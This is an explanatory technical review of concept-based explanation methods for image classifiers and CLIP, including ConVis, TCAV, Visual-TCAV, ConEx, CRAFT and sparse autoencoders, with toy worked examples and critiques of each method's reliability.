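ConVis shows how CLIP would represent each crop on its own. It never uses the representation of the whole image, which is what a classifier receives, so it doesn't show how a region affects that representation. In the toy model, h1 = 1 for a crop with only the first pixel and for a crop with only the second. Both crops would look like full evidence for whatever h1 stands for, even though blackening either pixel in the whole image leaves h1 unchanged.

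Cropping can also remove context that CLIP needs. Giulivi and Boracchi report that crops from the middle of a large aeroplane may not be recognisable as an aeroplane, and that crops of people often resemble clothing more than "person". CLIP might recognise both in the whole image. RISE with a phrase as the target is slower but answers the question more directly, because it measures how hiding a region changes the representation of the rest of the picture.

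In the cat/dog example, ConVis can therefore show that crops of the tiger resemble "feline", but not that the representation of the whole photograph retains this resemblance.

ConVis's vocabulary doesn't support Giulivi and Boracchi's other conclusion, that the method can explain "the entirety of the information encoded in CLIP's latent representation". They reduced WordNet's 117,000 concepts to about 7,000 by keeping 1,980 physical objects and the broader concepts above them. CLIP may also encode actions, moods, lighting and drawing style, which are not physical objects. They mention abstract concepts as future work, but even the full WordNet would cover only what people have named and defined.

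The claim that ConVis was the first method to map arbitrary concepts is also hard to accept. ConVis appeared in May 2024, but *CLIPCAM* (2022) had already combined Grad-CAM with CLIP to find objects and actions described in text. COCOA's captions, gScoreCAM and CLIP Surgery also came earlier. The new parts of ConVis are the rank score and the use of WordNet's definitions and hierarchy, which let a user move from "animal" to "feline" to "tiger" without inventing phrases.

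### Phrases for things that are not in the picture

A classifier limits users to maps for the classes on its list. With written phrases, a user can request a map for "submarine" in a photograph of a kitchen, and most methods will return one. LeGrad rescales every map so that its highest value is 1, which makes some patch look important however poorly the phrase matches the image.

Zhao and colleagues tried phrases that only partly fit the image. For a picture of horses, none of them white, "white" alone highlighted nothing, but "white horse" highlighted the horses. The map for "feed skis" likewise highlighted the skis. A reader who sees only the map for "white horse" could easily conclude that CLIP had detected a white horse.

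Both Li and colleagues and Bousselham and colleagues scored maps only for objects that were in the image. On photographs with a single object, their localisation tests therefore wouldn't penalise a method that highlighted that object for every phrase.

CLIP seems to contain some of the missing information, since *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* uses it to detect which objects and attributes in a description don't match the picture. A simple precaution is to report the similarity next to the map, along with the similarities of a few alternative phrases. ConVis has a slight advantage because its ranks are on a fixed scale, so the map of an absent concept can stay dim if the concept is narrow.

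### How much does the wording matter?

The methods differ in how they turn a concept into text. gScoreCAM uses the class name alone, LeGrad uses "A photo of a [class]", and ConVis uses a dictionary definition. CLIP Surgery averages the text representations from 85 templates.

In Grad-ECLIP's test on 60 photographs, the map for a matching adjective and noun was almost the same as the sum of the maps for the two words, with a cosine similarity of 0.975. Taking the larger of the two values at each point, instead of the sum, gave 0.962. If phrases generally behave this way, each descriptive word can add its own region to the map. WordNet's definition of a car mentions four wheels and an engine, so a map based on it may emphasise the wheels more than a map for "car" would.

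A map can also depend too little on the wording. CLIP's raw similarity maps share some bright spots with its map for the empty string, and these would appear for any phrase. Getting the same map after rewording the prompt therefore doesn't necessarily show that the map reflects the phrase's meaning. Comparing it with the map for an unrelated phrase is a better check.

CLIP can also match a familiar word to unexpected features of an image. Grad-ECLIP's map for "banana" highlighted the yellow colour in a photograph and a coloured drawing, but the curved outline in a pencil sketch. Zhao and colleagues infer that CLIP relies more on colour than on shape for this word, though a few pictures can't establish a general pattern. Even when the user chooses the phrase, CLIP's training determines which features of the image count as a match.

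### Backbones without a text network

Phrase maps don't work directly on a SimCLR backbone or a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, because neither has a text network that shares its embedding space. Fine-tuning can cause a similar problem for CLIP. If a developer fine-tunes only the image network on cats and dogs, it may no longer match the text network, and phrase maps become less reliable the more the image network changes.

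Example images can replace the phrase, as in the original version of COCOA. Lin and colleagues found that even one corpus image can work well and that using more than 20 made little difference.

Another option is to use CLIP, as a separate model, to interpret the classifier. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) prepares 25 short concept phrases for each class of a classifier, uses CLIP to map where each phrase applies in an image, and uses these maps to name what the classifier relies on. The classifier needs no text network, but the accuracy of the names depends on CLIP's maps. If a classifier responds to stripes, but CLIP misses them and finds "fur" in the same place, the explanation will name fur instead of stripes.

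## Can a map explain a concept or unit inside the network?

If the backbone has no text network, the user can take the target from inside the classifier. A single neuron gives one number per image, so any attribution method can map it, as the deconvnet did in 2013. A channel gives one number per cell, so the user first has to reduce these to a single number, and the way they do this affects the map. For example, if a channel responds to wheels and the photograph shows a car from the side, the gradient of the channel's mean reaches the pixels of both wheels, while the gradient of its highest value reaches only the wheel with the stronger response.

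It is harder to know what a unit stands for, because channels often don't match single concepts. With concept vectors, the user starts by naming a concept, then finds the direction v that stands for it in the representation and uses the dot product v·h as the target. In the toy model, v = (0, 0, 1) gives the target h3.

### Learning a concept vector from examples

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, get a vector for "striped" from photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. They run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations (the numbers the layer outputs). The concept vector is the direction of the classifier's weights, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and points towards the striped side. Many later methods skip the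 classifier and subtract the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. If striped photographs average (0.5, 0.4, 0.9) in the toy representation and random ones average (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the difference is (0, 0, 0.8), so h3 represents stripes.

Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how a class's logit changes with a small step in this direction:

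S(x) = ∇z_c(h) · v,

where ∇z_c(h) lists the slopes of the logit with respect to the layer's activations. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If a step towards "striped" raises the "zebra" logit for 90 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9.

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed the concept "dotted" for zebras at a layer where its score was misleadingly high.

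In two ImageNet classifiers, TCAV showed that "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" for aprons, although neither network had a class for these concepts. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a sign of moderate disease also had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade, which is consistent with the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

TCAV returns a number for a whole class rather than a map. To compare it with saliency maps, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. Fifty online workers who saw Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption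 was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Where, whether and how much

A concept vector can help show where in the image the network detects the concept, whether the concept affects a class, and by how much. In the toy model, suppose h1 stands for whiskers, h2 for a collar and h3 for water. The maps use Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

| Concept | Where (map of v·h) | Whether (slope of the cat logit along v) | How much (contribution to the cat logit) |
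|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Collar | (0, 0, 0.5, 0) | −1 | −0.5 |
| Water | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Water's map has the brightest pixel of any concept map, but water has no effect on the cat logit. A concept map, like a successful linear probe, is therefore not evidence that the classifier uses the concept. The concepts' contributions add up to the logit of 2.5 only because the three concept directions are perpendicular and cover the whole representation. Vectors for "car" and "wheel" would overlap, so their contributions would count some of the same evidence twice.

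A TCAV score depends on the sign of the slope for each image, but not on its size. This matters most at the last layer. With a linear head, the slope along v is w_c·v for every image, so the score is either 0 or 1, and slopes of 0.01 and 10 both give 1.

### Concept maps for a model without classes

Some networks, such as variational autoencoders, have no class scores to map. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, trained one with a 400-number representation on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. To get a vector for an attribute such as "smiling", they subtracted the average representation of faces without the attribute from the average for faces with it. They then took the dot product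 of this vector and a new face's representation, and mapped the gradient of the result with respect to the image's pixels.

The maps for eyebrows and hats highlighted the right places. For "smiling", guided backpropagation highlighted the mouth and chin, while a related method, Rectified Gradient, highlighted the teeth and cheeks. Two maps of the same target can therefore suggest different parts of the face as the ones the network uses to recognize a smile.

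The method had trouble mapping dark features. Brocki and Chung pasted a blue square into some training pictures and a black square into others. In both cases, the dot product clearly separated pictures with a square from pictures without one, so the representation contained the information. But only the blue square showed up properly in the map. The gradient step caused the problem, so a better concept vector would not have helped.

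The same procedure works on unlabelled data. For a slice of mouse olfactory bulb, Brocki and Chung treated each gene's activity at 267 spots as an image. They built a vector for each tissue layer from the 50 genes most correlated with a gene known to be active there. The maps for other genes highlighted the matching layers. All these results rely on visual inspection, and maps from guided backpropagation can easily mislead viewers.

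### When a concept is not a direction

A linear head needs the classes to be linearly separable, but training doesn't require concepts to be. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar) gives the example of a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose its representation has two numbers and places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear head can separate the four classes, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the others. Both groups average to (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction.

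Their solution is to represent a concept by a region. The concept density of a representation h is its average closeness to the examples with the concept minus its average closeness to those without:

ρ(h) = mean κ(h, positive examples) − mean κ(h, negative examples).

The function κ is large for nearby points and small for distant ones. With κ = exp(−distance²), the density is about 0.48 for tigers and zebras and −0.48 for lions and cows. Because the density is a single number, any attribution method can use it as a target.

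Crabbé and van der Schaar also score a whole class by the share of its images that fall inside the concept's region. For bird photographs, this score correlated at 0.86 with the true share of images that show the concept, compared with 0.52 for TCAV. The comparison is unfair to TCAV, which measures a concept's effect on the class, not how common the concept is. If every photograph of a cat in the toy example contained water, the region score for water would be 1, even though water has no effect on the cat logit.

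The maps correlated only weakly with ordinary class maps (below 0.25 in absolute value), so they add information that class maps don't provide. Maps for "loop" and "curvature" in handwritten digits had a correlation of 0.71, as expected for concepts that depend on the same strokes. These checks support the maps' plausibility but don't establish that any one map is correct.

### Visual-TCAV measures the size of the effect

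*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) tries to show both where a concept appears in an image and how much it contributes to the prediction. It computes a concept vector as a difference of average activations, then averages that vector over all positions to get one weight per channel. The concept map is the sum of the feature maps multiplied by these weights, followed by a ReLU. This is a class activation map that uses the concept's weights instead of the classifier head's.

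To measure the size of the effect, they apply Integrated Gradients to the feature maps instead of the pixels, starting from feature maps of all zeros. They keep the positive scores, give more weight to channels that match the concept, and sum the results over the cells that the concept map highlights. In one example, a network labelled an ox "dalmatian", and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. A class map for "dalmatian" could have highlighted the same hide without showing that the spots mattered.

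Dropping the negative scores makes a concept that lowers a class's logit look the same as one that has no effect on it. In the 2×2 example used for class activation maps, channel B lowers the cat logit by 0.5, but a concept that corresponds to channel B alone gets a contribution of 0 to "cat".

De Santis and colleagues tested the method on networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added a letter in a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures, then gave the networks pictures with the wrong letter. The more a network's accuracy dropped, the more it must have relied on the letters, and the concept contributions largely matched this reliance. TCAV scores were high for both objects and letters in all the networks trained with letters, so they did not show which mattered more.

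This seems to contradict the good result for TCAV with captions. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, because De Santis and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, followed by global average pooling. If only a linear head comes after the pooling, the slope is the same for every image, and TCAV could hardly have produced intermediate scores.

One network had learned to classify a picture as "zebra" whenever the letters for cucumber and taxi were both missing. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the zebra's own letter a contribution of almost zero, but a map can't highlight the absence of the other two letters, which was the real reason for the classification.

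### ConEx collects the concepts automatically

The user of Visual-TCAV has to think of each concept and collect pictures of it. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses other models to do this. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow legs" for a green heron, and GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, looks for them in the class's photographs. ConEx keeps a concept if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of these photographs and the outlines cover a minimum share of the object. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.

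ConEx then builds each concept vector from 100 outlined regions that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. For a new image, it multiplies the concept map by the LRP relevance for the class, so a region is bright only if it matches the concept and supports the class. It then blanks out the region where it detected the concept and weights the concept by the relative fall in the class probability, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a weight of 0.25. The final map is the weighted sum of the maps for all the class's concepts.

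The table shows insertion and deletion scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent. IIA is an earlier method from the same group.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 |
| IIA | 58.03 | 9.53 |
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 |

ConEx's lead over IIA is small, and it has an advantage in this test because it already weights concepts by the effect of deleting them. It also had the best scores on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds from which researchers can cleanly remove parts such as a beak or a wing. Elisha and colleagues gave it the five removable parts as its concepts, which again gave it an advantage.

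The user study is more informative about the concepts themselves. Fifty-eight participants saw a highlighted concept and chose the matching explanation from five candidates. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two methods that find concepts by grouping image regions or activations. People evidently find named parts easier to recognise, but the study doesn't show that the classifier uses them.

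Elisha and colleagues suggest that using concepts people understand may keep background artefacts out of an explanation. Leaving out an artefact is a fault if the classifier relies on it. For example, GPT-4o is unlikely to list a hospital's tag among the visible signs of a disease, so ConEx would have no concept for it. ConEx's concept list also starts from the class names, so its explanations are tied more closely to the end task than TCAV's are.

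### Concepts found without labels

Other methods first find directions that the network already uses, and the user names them afterwards. CRAFT, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), cuts photographs of one class into crops and puts the crops' activations into a table, with one row per crop. It then approximates this table by the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers. For example, if three crops have activations (2, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2), the two directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) are enough to reproduce the table. The first crop contains 2 of the first direction, the second contains 1 of the second, and the third contains 2 of the first and 1 of the second. These directions are the concepts, and the user works out what each one means from the crops in which it is strongest.

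CRAFT estimates a concept's importance by varying how much of the concept is present and recording how the class score changes. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT repeats the factorisation in an earlier layer. It can also trace each concept back to the pixels. CRAFT clearly beat earlier methods in two of the three scenarios that tested whether explanations helped people predict a classifier's output.

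Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2022, adapts LRP to single channels. It passes relevance back from the class logit to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all but one channel there to zero, and continues to the pixels. For "cat" in the toy model, keeping only h1 gives (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0), keeping only h2 gives (0, 0, −0.5, 0), and keeping only h3 gives zeros. The three maps add up to the class map, so the method splits the class map into parts that have names or could be given them. This helps when one bright region contains several kinds of evidence, but it adds nothing that the class map left out. The fourth pixel shows up only if relevance starts from h3 itself instead of the class logit.

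### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP and DINO

CRAFT looks for a few concepts in one class. A sparse autoencoder looks for thousands in a whole representation. It turns a representation e into a longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and reconstructs e from them:

e ≈ z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + b.

Each d_k is a learned direction, and training favors accurate reconstruction with few active features. A representation can hold more features than it has numbers. For example, two numbers can hold three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is active, with a value of 2, the representation is (−1, 1.74), so one feature accounts for both numbers.

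When the autoencoder works on the patch tokens of a vision transformer, every feature has a value for every patch. These values already form a map when arranged in a grid. The map shows which tokens carry the feature, though attention may have moved the information there from elsewhere in the image.

Researchers often judge such features by how well they reconstruct the representation or how few are active at once. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested whether these measures show that people can understand the features in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They trained autoencoders on the patches of DINOv2, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and an ordinary vision transformer. For each feature, a language model wrote a short explanation based on captions of patches from five images and the feature's values on them. The same or another language model then used this explanation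 to predict the feature's values on the patches of ten other images, five of them random. The score is the correlation between predicted and true values.

The usual measures did not correlate with this score or with one another, so a developer can't assume that an autoencoder with low reconstruction error has features that make sense. Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score in a user study, but the score still depends on the captions. A feature for a faint texture that no caption mentions would score badly even if a person could recognise it at once.

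### Do the features change the output?

A feature's map and its explanation both rely on correlation. To test whether the feature affects the output, researchers change it and run the rest of the model. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders* and found that only 10–15% of features could steer CLIP's output by their measure. A similar share of ordinary neurons could, but the autoencoder had thousands more features. Suppressing selected features also made CLIP more resistant to misleading text in pictures.

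Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use the same kind of intervention to name features. They give a vision-language model an empty image, increase the activation of one feature in its vision encoder and prompt the language model to describe the picture. If the answer mentions stripes, they name the feature "stripes". Larger language models gave better explanations, and combining this method with images that strongly activate the feature gave the best results. Such a name reflects the feature's effect on the output, although an empty image with one strong feature is far from anything in the training data.

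*Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids the separate autoencoder by training CLIP to produce sparse features from the start. These features keep the link to text that autoencoders trained only on CLIP's image network lose, and they too can steer a vision-language model. But they explain a new model, so a developer can't use them to find out what is inside the CLIP backbone of an existing cat/dog classifier.

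None of these experiments changes a feature and measures the effect on the logits of a small classifier on a frozen backbone. With a linear head on the same representation, one dot product gives this effect, since raising feature k by 1 changes the logit of class c by w_c·d_k.

### How far can a concept vector be trusted?

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same model can get very different explanations depending on which dataset supplies the concept examples. TCAV's significance test does little to catch this problem, because it draws new random images but keeps the same concept images. If every striped example is an animal on grass, all 500 vectors will partly represent grass.

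More examples help to a degree. In ConEx, the average similarity between a concept's vector and new regions that show the concept rose from 0.55 with 10 examples to 0.68 with 50, and then only to 0.71 with 200. But a larger set with the same bias still gives a biased vector.

The background is a common source of such bias. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) found that concept vectors often pick up the surroundings of their examples, and that even ways of randomising the background that take little compute reduce the problem. ConEx cuts out the concept instead. Its vectors had an average similarity of 0.68 to new examples, compared with 0.59 for vectors built from whole photographs, but this overstates the benefit because the new examples were also cut-out regions. Elisha and colleagues report that the vectors from regions also aligned better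 with the gradient of the class. This is weaker support than it seems, because a vector that copied the class gradient would get a perfect score.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. If a classifier can identify a bedroom more reliably than a pillow, "it contains a pillow" is a doubtful explanation of "bedroom". They recommend using only concepts that are easy to see. But a linear classifier may fail where the network itself succeeds, as in the example of tigers and zebras. Using a more flexible concept classifier can test this, but it may also learn a concept that the network never uses.

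People can also follow only a limited number of concepts, and in Ramaswamy and colleagues' studies, explanations became much less useful beyond 32. ConEx averages fewer than four concepts per ImageNet class, so its explanation of a single image stays well below that limit. A sparse autoencoder with thousands of features exceeds it unless something selects the few that matter for the image.

Concepts found without labels don't depend on a hand-picked set of examples, but Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found the features of sparse autoencoders to be unstable or fragile. If two training runs yield different features, it is hard to tell which belong to the backbone. Archetypal sparse autoencoders, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, build each direction from mixtures of real representations so that repeated runs agree more closely. Even stable features can miss what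 the user cares about. De Santis and colleagues note that autoencoders often fail to extract a concept important for the task, which is one reason to keep concept vectors learned from examples.

### What the user still has to supply

A class map shows where the evidence for a class is in the image. Concept methods take more work from the user, but they can also show what kind of evidence it is. Those that don't start from a class can show parts of the representation that the classification head doesn't use.

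| Method | What the user supplies | Location | Effect on a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Concept images, random images, a class | no | direction only |
| Concept saliency maps | Images with and without the concept | yes | no |
| Concept activation regions | Images with and without the concept | yes | no, only how often they occur together |
| Visual-TCAV | Concept images, random images, a class | yes | size, if positive |
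| ConEx | Images of each class | yes | size |
| CRAFT | Images of one class, then names | yes | size |
| Concept relevance propagation | A channel and a class, then a name | yes | size |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large set of images, then names | yes | only if the user changes the feature |

For the tiger that a cat/dog classifier labels "cat", the user could collect photographs of felines and other animals, use them to build a unit vector q for "feline", and make a saliency map of q·h. Suppose q·h is 5 for the tiger and 1 for the average photograph. If each unit widens the gap between the cat and dog logits by 0.8, the feline direction makes the tiger's gap 3.2 larger than the average photograph's. If the tiger's whole gap is 4 larger than average, "feline" accounts for most of the mistake.

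A vector for "furry" might account for much of the same 3.2, because most felines have fur. Adding hairless sphynx cats to the feline examples, and bears and rabbits to the non-feline ones, would help separate the two concepts. The user has to think of adding these examples, because the map would not look wrong without them.
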